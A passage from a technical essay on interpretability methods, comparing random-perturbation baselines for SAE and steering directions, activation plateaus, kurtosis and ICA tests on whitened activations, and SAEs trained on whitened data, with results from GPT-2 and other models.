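Fixing the PC1 coefficient damaged the models' predictions far more than fixing the coefficient of a random direction. Researchers test feature directions in a similar way: they push an activation along the direction, measure how much the model's predictions change, and compare that with the effect of random pushes. The result depends heavily on how they choose the random pushes. Between March and September 2024, a better baseline overturned two findings about GPT-2.

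### How the test works

Let x be an activation at some layer and u a unit vector. The researcher replaces x with x + αu, where α is the length of the push, and runs the remaining layers. If p is the model's original distribution over next tokens and q the new one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)), summed over all tokens y.

It is zero if the predictions stay the same and grows as they move apart. For small pushes,

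KL ≈ ½ α² uᵀFu

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction at that activation. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, use this approximation to compare steering vectors. Doubling the length of a small push quadruples the KL divergence, so a comparison between directions needs pushes of equal length.

### Why isotropic noise is a weak comparison

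Isotropic noise spreads its squared length evenly over the principal axes. If the activation eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/768, the top tenth of the axes hold 68 percent of the variance but receive only 10 percent of the noise. Most of the noise falls on axes where activations barely vary, and later layers may make little use of those axes. A direction could then have a larger effect than isotropic noise just because it lies in the high-variance part of the space.

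The average of uᵀFu is tr(F)/d for isotropic directions and about tr(FΣ)/tr(Σ) for covariance-matched ones. Suppose the activations have equal variance along k of the d axes and none along the rest, and the model is equally sensitive to those k axes and insensitive to the others. Covariance-matched noise then produces, on average, d/k times as much KL divergence as isotropic noise of the same length.

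Real models aren't necessarily most sensitive in the directions where their activations vary most. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) compares the top 15 principal components with the 15 directions of highest curvature in a Qwen model. The two subspaces overlapped about as little as random ones, with a mean cosine of 0.077. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), scrambling a low-variance part of the residual stream immediately changed how the model continued a text. Matching the covariance therefore controls for where activations vary, but doesn't guarantee equal sensitivity.

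### Early tests on SAEs

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced residual-stream activations in GPT-2 Small with their SAE reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence, depending on the layer. Changing only the activation's length to match the reconstruction had almost no effect, so the direction of the error was responsible. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) later re-examined this puzzling result.

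Gurnee noted that anisotropy might explain this result, which had looked like a serious flaw in SAEs. In the simple example above, a ratio between 2.2 and 4.5 would require the model to use about 170 to 350 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

Lindsey (2024), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, tested individual SAE latents in a four-layer transformer by setting an active latent to zero or doubling it, then measuring the increase in the model's loss. These changes increased the loss more than isotropic noise of the same size did, which suggested that later layers respond to SAE directions in particular. Lindsey called isotropic noise a weak baseline because SAE directions probably concentrate in the more important dimensions.

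Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, replaced isotropic noise with Gaussian samples that had the mean and covariance of real activations. They perturbed the last token of 10-token passages after GPT-2 Small's first layer. A push towards the activation from an unrelated passage changed the predictions sooner than a push towards a Gaussian sample. They used the difference between two real activations as a stand-in for a small set of features, so this result suggested the model was especially sensitive to feature directions. Isotropic pushes had much less effect than pushes towards real activations or Gaussian samples.

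### The base activation in the baseline

These pushes had a flaw that matching the covariance didn't fix. Each ran from the current activation x towards a target t, and moving a fraction s of the way gives

x + s(t − x) = (1 − s)x + st.

Pushing an activation x toward a target t adds part of t but also erases part of x. If x and t are independent and equally far from the mean, the push has a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71, with the direction that moves x straight back to the mean, so half of its squared length goes into erasing what the model was representing. Adding the decoder direction of an inactive SAE latent doesn't subtract anything from x, so comparing the two is unfair. Lindsey had already found that removing a latent did much more damage than doubling it.

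Lee and Heimersheim solved this by taking the difference between two random samples, neither of which is the current activation. They compared five kinds of direction, where z, z₁ and z₂ are covariance-matched Gaussian samples and r, r₁ and r₂ are real activations from other text:

| Direction | Formula | Reflects the activation covariance | Subtracts the current activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | random unit vector | no | no |
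| Gaussian difference | z − x | yes | yes |
| Gaussian mixture | z₁ − z₂ | yes | no |
| Real difference | r − x | yes | yes |
| Real mixture | r₁ − r₂ | yes | no |

The difference z₁ − z₂ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance 2Σ, because the means cancel. When both are scaled to the same fixed length, it has the same distribution as a single centred sample E D^(1/2) ε, so one draw is enough.

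Lee and Heimersheim perturbed layer 6 of GPT-2 Small at about 2 million token positions, using perturbations of length 0 to 101. Two real activations at that layer were 82 apart on average. For both real and Gaussian samples, directions computed by subtracting the current activation changed the model's predictions more than directions computed without the subtraction. Without it, real and Gaussian samples had almost the same effect. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier post saying he was less confident in the sensitive-direction result.

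The real and Gaussian pushes both included subtraction, so subtraction alone can't explain the earlier gap. The endpoints may also have mattered. A long enough push towards a real activation ends at a point where the model makes an ordinary prediction for a different text, while a Gaussian target is unlike the activations the model normally processes.

### SAE errors and directions against the new baseline

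SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful when the Gaussian mixture was the baseline. SAE reconstructions generally produced a KL divergence close to that of Gaussian or real mixtures at the same distance, although the gap varied considerably between layers. At layer 6, SAEs with different numbers of active latents all came close to the Gaussian baseline.

The comparison still slightly favours the baseline, because SAE errors also erase part of the current activation. If an SAE's error is uncorrelated with its reconstruction, the step from x to x̂ has a cosine of about √FVU with the direction from x back to the mean. At an FVU of 0.1 this is 0.32, while the mixture's cosine averages zero. We should therefore expect some excess damage from SAE errors.

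SAE errors can be non-random even if they cause the same damage as covariance-matched noise. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear map from the original activation can predict about half of the error vector.

Lee and Heimersheim also pushed activations along the decoder directions of SAE latents that were inactive in the passage. These directions were more influential than isotropic noise for all the SAEs, but more influential than the Gaussian mixture for only some. SAEs with fewer active latents had more influential directions.

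The effects also depended on the type of SAE. Among three SAEs with about 30 active latents per token, the purely end-to-end SAE's directions had the smallest effects. One might expect the opposite, since end-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that the end-to-end SAE's directions may be more isotropic than those of ordinary SAEs.

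The conclusion can depend on the length of the perturbation. For end-to-end SAEs, perturbations along the reconstruction error had little effect up to a length of about 50, then the KL divergence rose sharply. A test at one length would miss this change. These results are averages over tokens, and Lee and Heimersheim found the pattern less clear in individual curves.

### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel's other experiment varied the starting point instead of the direction. If a model stores features in superposition, it needs some way to suppress the interference between them, so small random perturbations should have little effect on a real activation, which would sit on an "activation plateau". When they rotated real activations towards random ones, the KL divergence barely changed for the first 40 degrees, whereas it rose immediately when they started from covariance-matched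 Gaussian samples. They subtracted the starting point when computing the perturbation in both cases, so this comparison doesn't have the same imbalance.

KL divergence can exaggerate plateaus because it grows with the square of the perturbation's size when the perturbation is small, so even a linear network would give a curve that starts out flat. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) found step-like KL curves even for perturbations at the final layer, just before the unembedding, where no later layer could correct anything. The paper therefore measured the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed activations after the last layer. In a linear network this distance would grow in proportion to the perturbation, so a plateau in it is better evidence of error correction than a plateau in KL divergence.

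Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced the plateaus to the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large. They interpolated between the activations of two prompts that differed only in their last token. Plateaus became flatter, and the jump between them sharper, when more layers separated the perturbation from the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that such stable regions emerge during training and are more sharply defined in larger models.

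In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared real activations with random vectors of similar length, coordinate-permuted activations and covariance-matched Gaussian samples. Real activations usually grew moderately in length from one layer to the next, while the artificial ones often shrank.

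At the best layer in each model, this growth distinguished real activations from covariance-matched samples with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real activation scores higher than a randomly chosen covariance-matched sample, so 0.5 is chance.

They also moved along a circle from one activation to another and measured how fast the output of later layers changed. Pairs of real activations had a barrier between them, a section where the output changed especially fast, while pairs of artificial activations had none. Barrier height separated real from artificial pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996. Sensitivity at the activation itself did not separate them, so a flat region around a single point is weaker evidence than a barrier between two points.

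These differences go beyond the mean and covariance, but they don't show which directions are features. Combinations of SAE latents test that more directly.

### Building activations from SAE latents

If SAE latents are the model's features, adding up a plausible set of them should produce something that behaves like a real activation. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small. They took the active latents of a real activation, replaced each with another latent, kept the original values and decoded the result. In one version, each replacement was active about as often as the original. In another, the replacements also reproduced the cosine similarities between the strongest latent and the rest. In a third, they chose the replacements at random.

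They first pushed real activations towards each kind of target and recorded how long the push was when the output changed fastest. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance in the table is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so a lower value means the target behaved more like a real activation. "Relative" means they measured each push as a fraction of the distance to its target.

| Target | Mean length at fastest change | KS distance, fixed lengths | KS distance, relative lengths |
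|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance-matched Gaussian | 26.2 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Random latents | 25.7 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Latents matched on frequency | 24.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Latents matched on frequency and cosine | 21.7 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that real activations are not just a "bag of SAE latents", because matching the cosines made the artificial targets behave more realistically. But much of that improvement came from those targets being closer to the starting point. With relative lengths, matching the cosines as well as the frequencies lowered the KS distance only from 0.27 to 0.22, and random latents were slightly closer to real activations, at 0.19. All these perturbations also subtracted the current activation, so the gap between real and Gaussian targets may depend on the effect Lee and Heimersheim found.

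The plateau results are more convincing. Giglemiani and colleagues moved each kind of activation towards a random one. Real activations had the flattest plateaus. Activations built from latents matched on both properties had plateaus similar to those of covariance-matched Gaussian samples, and those matched on frequency alone had the steepest curves. SAE reconstruction error explained little of the difference, so the sums of latents lack something else that real activations have, perhaps the right combinations of latents, since the procedure did not control which latents occur together.

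### Random controls for steering

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it generates text, in order to change its behaviour. One common method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), uses the average difference in activations between paired examples with and without the behaviour. As with SAE directions, adding a random vector instead tests whether the effect depends on the particular vector.

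Recent studies usually match the length of the random vectors but differ in the covariance they use. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five isotropic Gaussian vectors with the same length as the steering vector. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a series of stricter controls, drawing directions from the whole space, a random subspace, and the subspace of the top principal components.

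Removing a direction needs a different control from adding one. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a fitted direction at every layer cut the number of responses showing an unwanted behaviour from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test, and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random unit direction instead left 19 and 23. However, projecting out a unit direction v changes the activation x by |v·x|, so removing different unit directions can change it by different amounts. For an isotropic random direction, the change is typically only 1/√d of the activation's length, where d is its dimension. The random removal did change the wording of most responses, but a control direction along which activations have similar variance to the fitted one would be fairer.

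Random directions can also be built from real activations. *Finding features in transformers*, a research update on LessWrong, uses differences between activations from unrelated web passages. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, contrastive directions for language, programming language and gender left the plateau after much smaller rotations than these random differences did. SAE directions mostly behaved like the random ones.

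Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked whether models respond more strongly to a single feature direction than to a mixture of two. They rotated activations towards two directions and their mixtures, and recorded when the effect on a later layer crossed a threshold. After dividing by the threshold for each direction alone, they fitted the crossing points to

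|a|^p + |b|^p = 1

where a and b are the parts of the push along the two directions. If p = 2, a mixture crosses the threshold as easily as either direction alone. If p is larger, an even mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long.

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Optimised for large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
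| Averaged differences of random activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Isotropic | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |

The contrastive result also held in five other models. The effect is small, since at p = 2.42 an even mixture needs a push only 6 percent longer. Isotropic and covariance-matched controls give similar results here, probably because dividing by each direction's threshold removes differences in overall sensitivity.

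This also explains how SAE directions can have p above 2 even though they looked like random directions in the LessWrong update. That test measured how easily a perturbation along a direction leaves the plateau, while p measures the direction's advantage over mixtures. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim caution that, in preliminary experiments, searching for directions with high p also found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

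### Matching the amount of disruption

Perturbations of equal length can disrupt a model by very different amounts, so Luo and colleagues scaled each vector until it caused a KL divergence of about 0.1 on unrelated prompts. At that strength, a CAA vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic shifted the model's preference between two answers by an average of 4.23 logits.

They compared it with 320 random vectors of each of three types. The first type was isotropic, and the second came from the subspace spanned by the top eight principal components. For the third, they randomly reversed the sign of each paired difference before averaging.

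| Random vectors | 95th percentile of effect | Vectors beating CAA | Standard deviation of cosine with CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 |
| Top eight components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 |
| Random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 |

The isotropic vectors had an average effect of 1.12, so disruption alone could account for about a quarter of the CAA effect. CAA had a significantly larger effect than the isotropic and principal-component controls, but its difference from the random-sign control did not meet the study's strict significance threshold of 0.01 (adjusted p = 0.016).

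Some of the stricter controls pointed in nearly the same direction as the steering vector. The squared cosine between a random direction in an eight-dimensional subspace and a fixed unit vector averages one eighth of the squared length of that vector's projection onto the subspace. The cosines' standard deviation of 0.34 therefore implies that about 90 percent of the CAA vector's squared length lay along the top eight components. All four random-sign vectors that beat CAA had cosines above 0.8 with it. A control that matches the covariance this closely can include the effect under test, which is the objection to covariance matching discussed earlier.

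Luo and colleagues recommend reporting each random vector's cosine with the CAA vector alongside its effect. Among all their random vectors, those with a cosine of about 0.3 produced 73 percent of CAA's effect. Beating isotropic noise therefore shows that CAA works better than nearly perpendicular directions, but not that it is the only effective direction. Their detailed comparison covers one behaviour and one layer.

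Other steering vectors have a clearer advantage. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares CAA with random vectors of the same length, vectors from shuffled labels, and vectors that cause the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. Across 109 combinations of settings, CAA had an average effect of 0.124 on held-out examples, while all three controls stayed near zero.

### A recipe for random perturbations

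1. **Match the covariance.** Draw directions from a centred Gaussian with the covariance of activations at the same layer. Leave out tokens with massive activations, or nearly all the draws may point along PC1. Record each draw's cosine with the direction under test.
2. **Exclude the current activation.** Don't define a random direction as a target minus x. If the tested push itself removes part of x, as an ablation or SAE error does, give the random pushes the same cosine with x − μ.
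3. **Match the length.** Scale all pushes equally at each token. For steering, add a comparison at equal KL divergence on unrelated text, because equal lengths can cause unequal disruption.
4. **Report the whole curve.** Vary the length from zero to the typical distance between two real activations. Plot both KL divergence and the distance at a later layer, and show how much the curves vary across tokens and random draws.

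Differences between real activations are a useful additional control because they keep non-Gaussian structure that Gaussian samples lack. Averaging many differences, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do, makes the result closer to Gaussian noise.

Isotropic noise is the right choice for measuring robustness to errors that have no preferred direction. For example, rounding every coordinate to a fixed grid with spacing h gives each one an error with variance of about h²/12. If the grid is fine enough, these errors are nearly independent, so isotropic noise models them well. Covariance-matched noise would put too much of the error on the high-variance axes and misestimate the damage. Floating-point rounding is different because its errors grow with the size of each coordinate, so massive activations receive larger errors.

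## Testing for structure after whitening, and training on whitened data

Whitened activations have the same covariance as white noise, so the two can differ only in statistics other than the mean and covariance. Principal component analysis can't find such differences, because every direction has variance 1. Sparse features can still make some directions distinguishable, because the activations' projections onto those directions are far from Gaussian.

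### Why white Gaussian noise has no special directions

The density of white Gaussian noise in d dimensions is

p(z) = (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−‖z‖²/2).

The density of Gaussian white noise z depends only on the length of z. Rotation doesn't change that length, so rotated noise has the same distribution as the original. A sample of any size therefore gives no evidence for one set of axes over another.

Independent non-Gaussian sources do have preferred axes. Suppose x = As, where the entries of s are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and A is an unknown invertible matrix. If W is the whitening matrix, then z = WAs. Since z and s both have the identity matrix as their covariance,

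(WA)(WA)ᵀ = I,

so WA is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Whitening therefore leaves a single unknown rotation, as *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) explains. If the sources were Gaussian, every rotation would fit equally well. If no more than one of them is Gaussian, only one rotation makes the recovered sources independent, apart from their order and signs. Independent component analysis (ICA) is the search for that rotation, and *Latent Variable Models in the Era of Industrial Big Data* (2022) calls the need for non-Gaussian sources its "fundamental restriction".

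After whitening, the four-point rectangle from the first section becomes a square with points at (±1, ±1). Along the horizontal axis, the readings are all 1 or −1, with a kurtosis of 1. Along the diagonal, they are √2, 0, 0 and −√2, with a kurtosis of 2. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, so the two coordinate axes are the least Gaussian directions. They are also the two independent sources. If we rotate the square, these directions rotate with it.

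White Gaussian noise is the right null for testing whether whitened data have structure beyond their mean and covariance. For affine-invariant statistics, this test is the same as comparing raw activations with covariance-matched noise. Each noise draw needs the same treatment as the data, including whitening with its own sample covariance.

### Searching for non-Gaussian directions

Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, describe ICA as a search for unit vectors w that maximize or minimize the average of G(w·z), where G measures departure from a Gaussian. The fourth power is a classical choice for G, but a few outliers can dominate the average, so researchers usually prefer slower-growing functions such as log cosh.

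The search needs a lot of data. Ricci and colleagues studied white data with one non-Gaussian direction and Gaussian noise in all the others. Efficient algorithms need on the order of d² samples to find that direction, and FastICA, the most popular algorithm, needs on the order of d⁴. With only d² samples, FastICA returned a direction whose overlap with the true one was about 1/√d, no better than a random guess. For d = 768, d² is about 590,000 and d⁴ is about 350 billion. These figures show scaling rather than exact requirements, and strongly non-Gaussian data are easier. On patches of natural images, FastICA succeeded with a number of samples proportional to d².

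A search can also find directions that look non-Gaussian in pure noise. If a direction w points at one of N samples of d-dimensional white Gaussian noise, that sample has length about √d, so it alone adds about d²/N to the average fourth power along w. With d = 768 and N = 100,000, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) along w is about 5.8, even though the true value is zero. With a million samples it is still about 0.6. A researcher who searches for directions should therefore run the same search on noise, or measure the kurtosis on tokens that the search didn't use.

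ICA returns a full set of components whether or not the data contain that many sources. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024), which applies ICA to Llama 3 70B, notes that when there are fewer sources than components, some components will contain only noise.

### The kurtosis test

Suppose a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens, and its strength when active is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Over all tokens, the feature's variance is p and its average fourth power is 3p, so its excess kurtosis is 3/p − 3. For a feature active on 1 percent of tokens, this is 297.

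Mixing features brings the kurtosis close to zero. If independent sources have variance 1 and excess kurtosis κᵢ, the excess kurtosis along a unit vector w is

Σ wᵢ⁴ κᵢ.

In an equal mixture of n sources, each wᵢ⁴ is 1/n², so the mixture's excess kurtosis is κ/n. A direction that isolates one of these features has an excess kurtosis of 297, while a direction that mixes 3,000 of them equally has an excess kurtosis of about 0.1.

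Superposition makes the contrast much smaller. In the earlier example of 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, the excess kurtosis was only about 0.4 along a feature's direction and 0.05 along a random one. The feature direction still stands out, but mostly because the excess kurtosis varies so little across random directions.

To test a proposed direction:

1. Whiten the activations with W = D^(−1/2) Eᵀ.
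2. Convert the direction to whitened coordinates. A decoder direction v becomes Wv, and a direction for reading activations becomes D^(1/2) Eᵀ v. Scale the result to length one.
3. Compute the excess kurtosis of the activations along it, on tokens that played no part in choosing it.
4. Do the same for several thousand random unit vectors in the whitened space, and report how many score at least as high.

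The third step should use the linear reading w·z rather than the latent's activation after its threshold, because the threshold itself creates sparsity. A ReLU latent applied to white Gaussian noise, with any direction and a threshold that lets it fire on 1 percent of samples, has an output kurtosis of about 450.

Zero is a poor reference for the fourth step, even with ideal data. The standard error of excess kurtosis for Gaussian data is about √(24/N), or 0.015 with 100,000 tokens. The equal mixture of 3,000 features would have an excess kurtosis more than six standard errors above zero, although it isolates none of them.

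High kurtosis also isn't a requirement for a real feature. If a property is simply present or absent, and present with probability p, its excess kurtosis is

1/(p(1 − p)) − 6.

The excess kurtosis of a binary property that holds with probability p is zero at p = 0.21 and −2 at p = 0.5. A property such as "this text is in French", in a data set that is half French, would therefore have unusually light tails, and ranking directions from highest to lowest kurtosis would put it at the bottom.

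Researchers have also applied kurtosis to the weights of decoder directions. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* uses it to measure how unevenly each direction spreads over a layer's neurons. Almost all directions had higher kurtosis than random normal vectors, although about 92 percent were spread over many neurons. This shows that the neurons are special axes for the dictionary, but not whether the activations along a direction are non-Gaussian.

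### Tokens of different lengths

Variation in length between tokens gives every direction heavy tails. Suppose each activation is z = r g, where g is white Gaussian noise and r is an independent random scale. The kurtosis along any direction is then

3 · average(r⁴) / (average(r²))².

Suppose each activation is r g, where g is a standard Gaussian vector and r is a scale that varies by token. If r is ten times as large for 1 percent of tokens as for the rest, the excess kurtosis is about 74 in every direction. Whitening doesn't reduce it, because whitening rescales directions, not individual tokens. Every direction therefore looks like a sparse feature if its excess kurtosis is compared with zero. Comparing it with that of random directions in the same whitened data correctly shows no sparse features, because rotation doesn't change the distribution of r g.

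A search such as ICA can find directions aligned with the whitened activations of largest norm, so a few random directions aren't a sufficient control. A better null replaces each whitened activation z with ‖z‖u, where u is a random unit vector drawn separately for each activation. This keeps every activation's norm and removes any preferred direction.

Another option is to scale all activations to the same length before centring and whitening. Liu and Han (2026) found in *ICA Lens* that this also makes ICA more stable. With a million GPT-2 activations, FastICA met a strict convergence criterion in 8 of 12 layers with rescaling and in 2 without it. Whitening can make the lengths unequal again, so the comparison with random directions is still necessary.

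### Kurtosis in language models

Liu and Han measured excess kurtosis in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million token positions and 32,768 random directions per layer. After they rescaled the activations to length one, projections onto random directions were close to Gaussian. Decoder directions from published SAEs had higher kurtosis, and ICA directions had the highest. SAE training doesn't maximise kurtosis, so this is evidence that SAEs capture structure beyond the covariance.

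However, the random directions were drawn uniformly in the raw space, not the whitened one. Projections onto such directions mostly reflect the high-variance principal components. If the low-variance components all have heavier tails, an SAE direction that depends mainly on them would beat the baseline without being unusual among directions that depend on the same components. Drawing the random directions uniformly in the whitened space would rule out this explanation.

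The ICA result is partly expected because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. But if Gaussian noise replaced GPT-2's activations, pointing a direction at a single sample would produce an excess kurtosis of only about 0.6. The components that Liu and Han describe have much higher values: 298 for the word "after", 31 for video-game discussion, and 23 for repeated section headings. Annotators found a usable description for 142 of 150 randomly chosen components, but they examined only ICA components, so we don't know how many random directions would also have received a usable description.

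Components with higher kurtosis tended to require less context to reproduce their activations (rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50). The kurtosis test therefore favours features tied to particular words or short phrases over features that track a topic or an earlier part of the text.

ICA also beat principal component analysis on sparse probing. When ICA keeps all d components, its scores are a rotation of the whitened principal-component scores, so both sets of scores contain the same information. The advantage must come from the choice of axes, and in white Gaussian noise no set of axes would be better than another.

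### Dictionary learning on Gaussian data

Let L(B) be the lowest average loss that a dictionary B can reach on white Gaussian noise. Rotating the noise and the dictionary together leaves every error and every latent value the same, and the rotated noise has the same distribution. So for any rotation Q,

L(QB) = L(B).

Infinitely many dictionaries are therefore tied for best, and the random seed and the sample determine which one training finds. Two runs on separate samples should produce directions that match about as well as random directions do.

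A dictionary trained on white noise would still get a respectable reconstruction score, although there are no features to find. By the A/(1 + A) estimate from the section on random dictionaries, 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 64 active latents, explain about 45 percent of the variance of white noise. A trained dictionary should do at least as well.

Theory also predicts that the learned dictionary keeps getting finer as it grows. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analyses SAEs that penalise total activation, under the idealised assumption that the encoder finds the best possible code. If two latents with unit directions w₁ and w₂ rebuild a point at distance r from the bias, then

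r = ‖a₁w₁ + a₂w₂‖ ≤ a₁ + a₂.

A single latent that points at the data point needs a total activation of only r. With enough latents, an optimal solution therefore gives each data point its own latent, unless several points lie on the same ray from the bias or a point is so close to the bias that the penalty outweighs the error. Points drawn from Gaussian noise in two or more dimensions almost never share a ray, so the dictionary can keep splitting latents until it has memorised the sample. Seeing a larger SAE split one latent into several narrower ones is therefore not, by itself, evidence of finer features in the model.

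In one dimension, the same analysis gives a dense variable exactly two latents with opposite directions, one for each side of its median. A single Gaussian variable would also produce such a pair.

*Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) proves that under a probabilistic model of sparse signals, the dictionary learning loss very likely has a local minimum near the true dictionary. The result covers noisy data and dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, but it doesn't guarantee that training will reach that minimum.

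Some methods miss sparse structure. *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* (2024) analyses a small autoencoder that has a linear decoder and compresses its input instead of expanding it into a large dictionary. On sparse Gaussian data in high dimensions, training followed the same path as on ordinary white noise. A method that scores no better on whitened activations than on noise may therefore have missed structure in them.

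### Training SAEs on whitened data

The ICA argument is a reason to whiten activations before training an SAE as well as before testing one. Whitening has been standard in sparse coding since Olshausen and Field's 1996 work on natural images, according to Sarawatula and Klindt, but SAE researchers have mostly left it out.

Their own simulation has two sparse sources in two dimensions. They tried about a million pairs of dictionary directions and recorded how sparse the recovered sources were and how well each pair matched the truth. The pairs that gave the sparsest sources were the most accurate only after whitening.

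ICA relies on the same effect, which requires no more sources than dimensions. Whitening then makes the source directions perpendicular, but it can't do that for 24,576 features in 768 dimensions. If those features are independent, equally strong and randomly oriented, their covariance is already almost white, so whitening changes little. Any benefit from whitening in a real SAE must come from activations that violate these assumptions, for example because features are correlated or a few directions dominate.

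Sarawatula and Klindt tested whitening on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents. They trained 12 pairs of ReLU SAEs and 8 pairs of TopK SAEs on 500 million tokens each. In each pair, one SAE used whitened activations and the other used raw ones.

They scored the SAEs with SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether removing 20 latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant property, such as gender when it should predict profession. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether removing 20 latents linked to one class damages the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes. The loss score measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activations.

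| Score | ReLU, raw | ReLU, whitened | TopK, raw | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Loss score | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Probing accuracy rose by about 7 percent for both types. The gain of 0.055, averaged over several pairs, is larger than the 0.035 that Chanin found necessary to tell two single runs apart. Explained variance fell by about 5 percent.

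SCR and TPP improved significantly only for the ReLU SAEs. The paper reports a 372 percent gain in TPP, but the starting score was 0.021. Even after whitening, the ReLU SAEs scored below the unwhitened TopK SAEs on both measures.

Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that ReLU SAEs benefit more from whitening because they can use many weakly active latents to represent one concept. A difference in sparsity could also explain the larger benefit. The activity penalty applies to raw values in one SAE and whitened values in the other, so the same penalty coefficient can lead to different numbers of active latents. The results tables don't list these numbers. The TopK comparison is cleaner because both SAEs in a pair have the same target number of active latents, 80 or 160.

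The probing result also needs a random baseline. Projections onto random directions mostly reflect the leading principal components in the raw space but reflect all components equally in the whitened space, so a random SAE might also probe better on whitened activations. If it gained as much as the trained SAE, whitening would have made concepts easier to read without improving what the SAE learned.

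### Why reconstruction gets worse

Whitening gives all axes equal weight, including low-variance axes that may contain only noise. Suppose 100 of 768 axes carry features with variance 1, and every axis also has noise with variance 0.01. The other 668 axes account for 6 percent of the total variance before whitening and 87 percent after it. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that their SAEs may use part of their limited capacity on such directions.

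This can happen even though they convert each reconstruction back to the original units before computing the error, because the TopK rule still ranks latents by their whitened values. Suppose one latent has a whitened value of 3 along an axis with variance 0.01, and another has a value of 1 along an axis with variance 4. In the original units they contribute 0.3 and 2. If the rule can keep only one, it keeps the first, which leaves a squared error of 4. Keeping the second would leave an error of 0.09.

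Low-variance parts of the residual stream aren't always noise, since scrambling one can immediately change the text a model generates (see the section on random perturbations). Whitening makes an SAE more likely to find features in these parts, but also causes it to fit more noise.

*Geometric Stability* (2026) computes a representation's stability score from cosine distances. Whitening lowered one representation's score from 0.98 to 0.50, which the paper interprets as noise amplification. But removing the top 30 principal components from the raw data lowered the score even more, to 0.28. The high original score therefore depended heavily on a few dominant components, and whitening shrinks these, which could explain much of the drop.

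### Later tests of whitening

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on whitened activations from four models. The table gives the fraction of variance unexplained on ordinary tokens, excluding those with extreme lengths.

| Model | Total, raw | Total, whitened | Outside PC1, raw | Outside PC1, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.094 | 0.107 | 0.136 | 0.134 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.229 | 0.227 |
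| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.194 | 0.198 | 0.200 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.278 | 0.228 |

Total error rose in three of the four models, in line with Sarawatula and Klindt's result. The error outside PC1 hardly changed in those three, so nearly all of the added error lies along PC1, which whitening shrinks. The extra reconstruction error did no measurable harm to Gemma's predictions: over all tokens, its next-token loss was 3.041 with the whitened SAE and 3.042 with the standard one.

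Delisle and Tan's whitening was incomplete, especially in Qwen (see the section on PC1). In Gemma, the constant they added to every eigenvalue was slightly smaller than the average variance outside PC1. They compared reconstruction and model loss, so the gains in probing, SCR and TPP still lack an independent replication.

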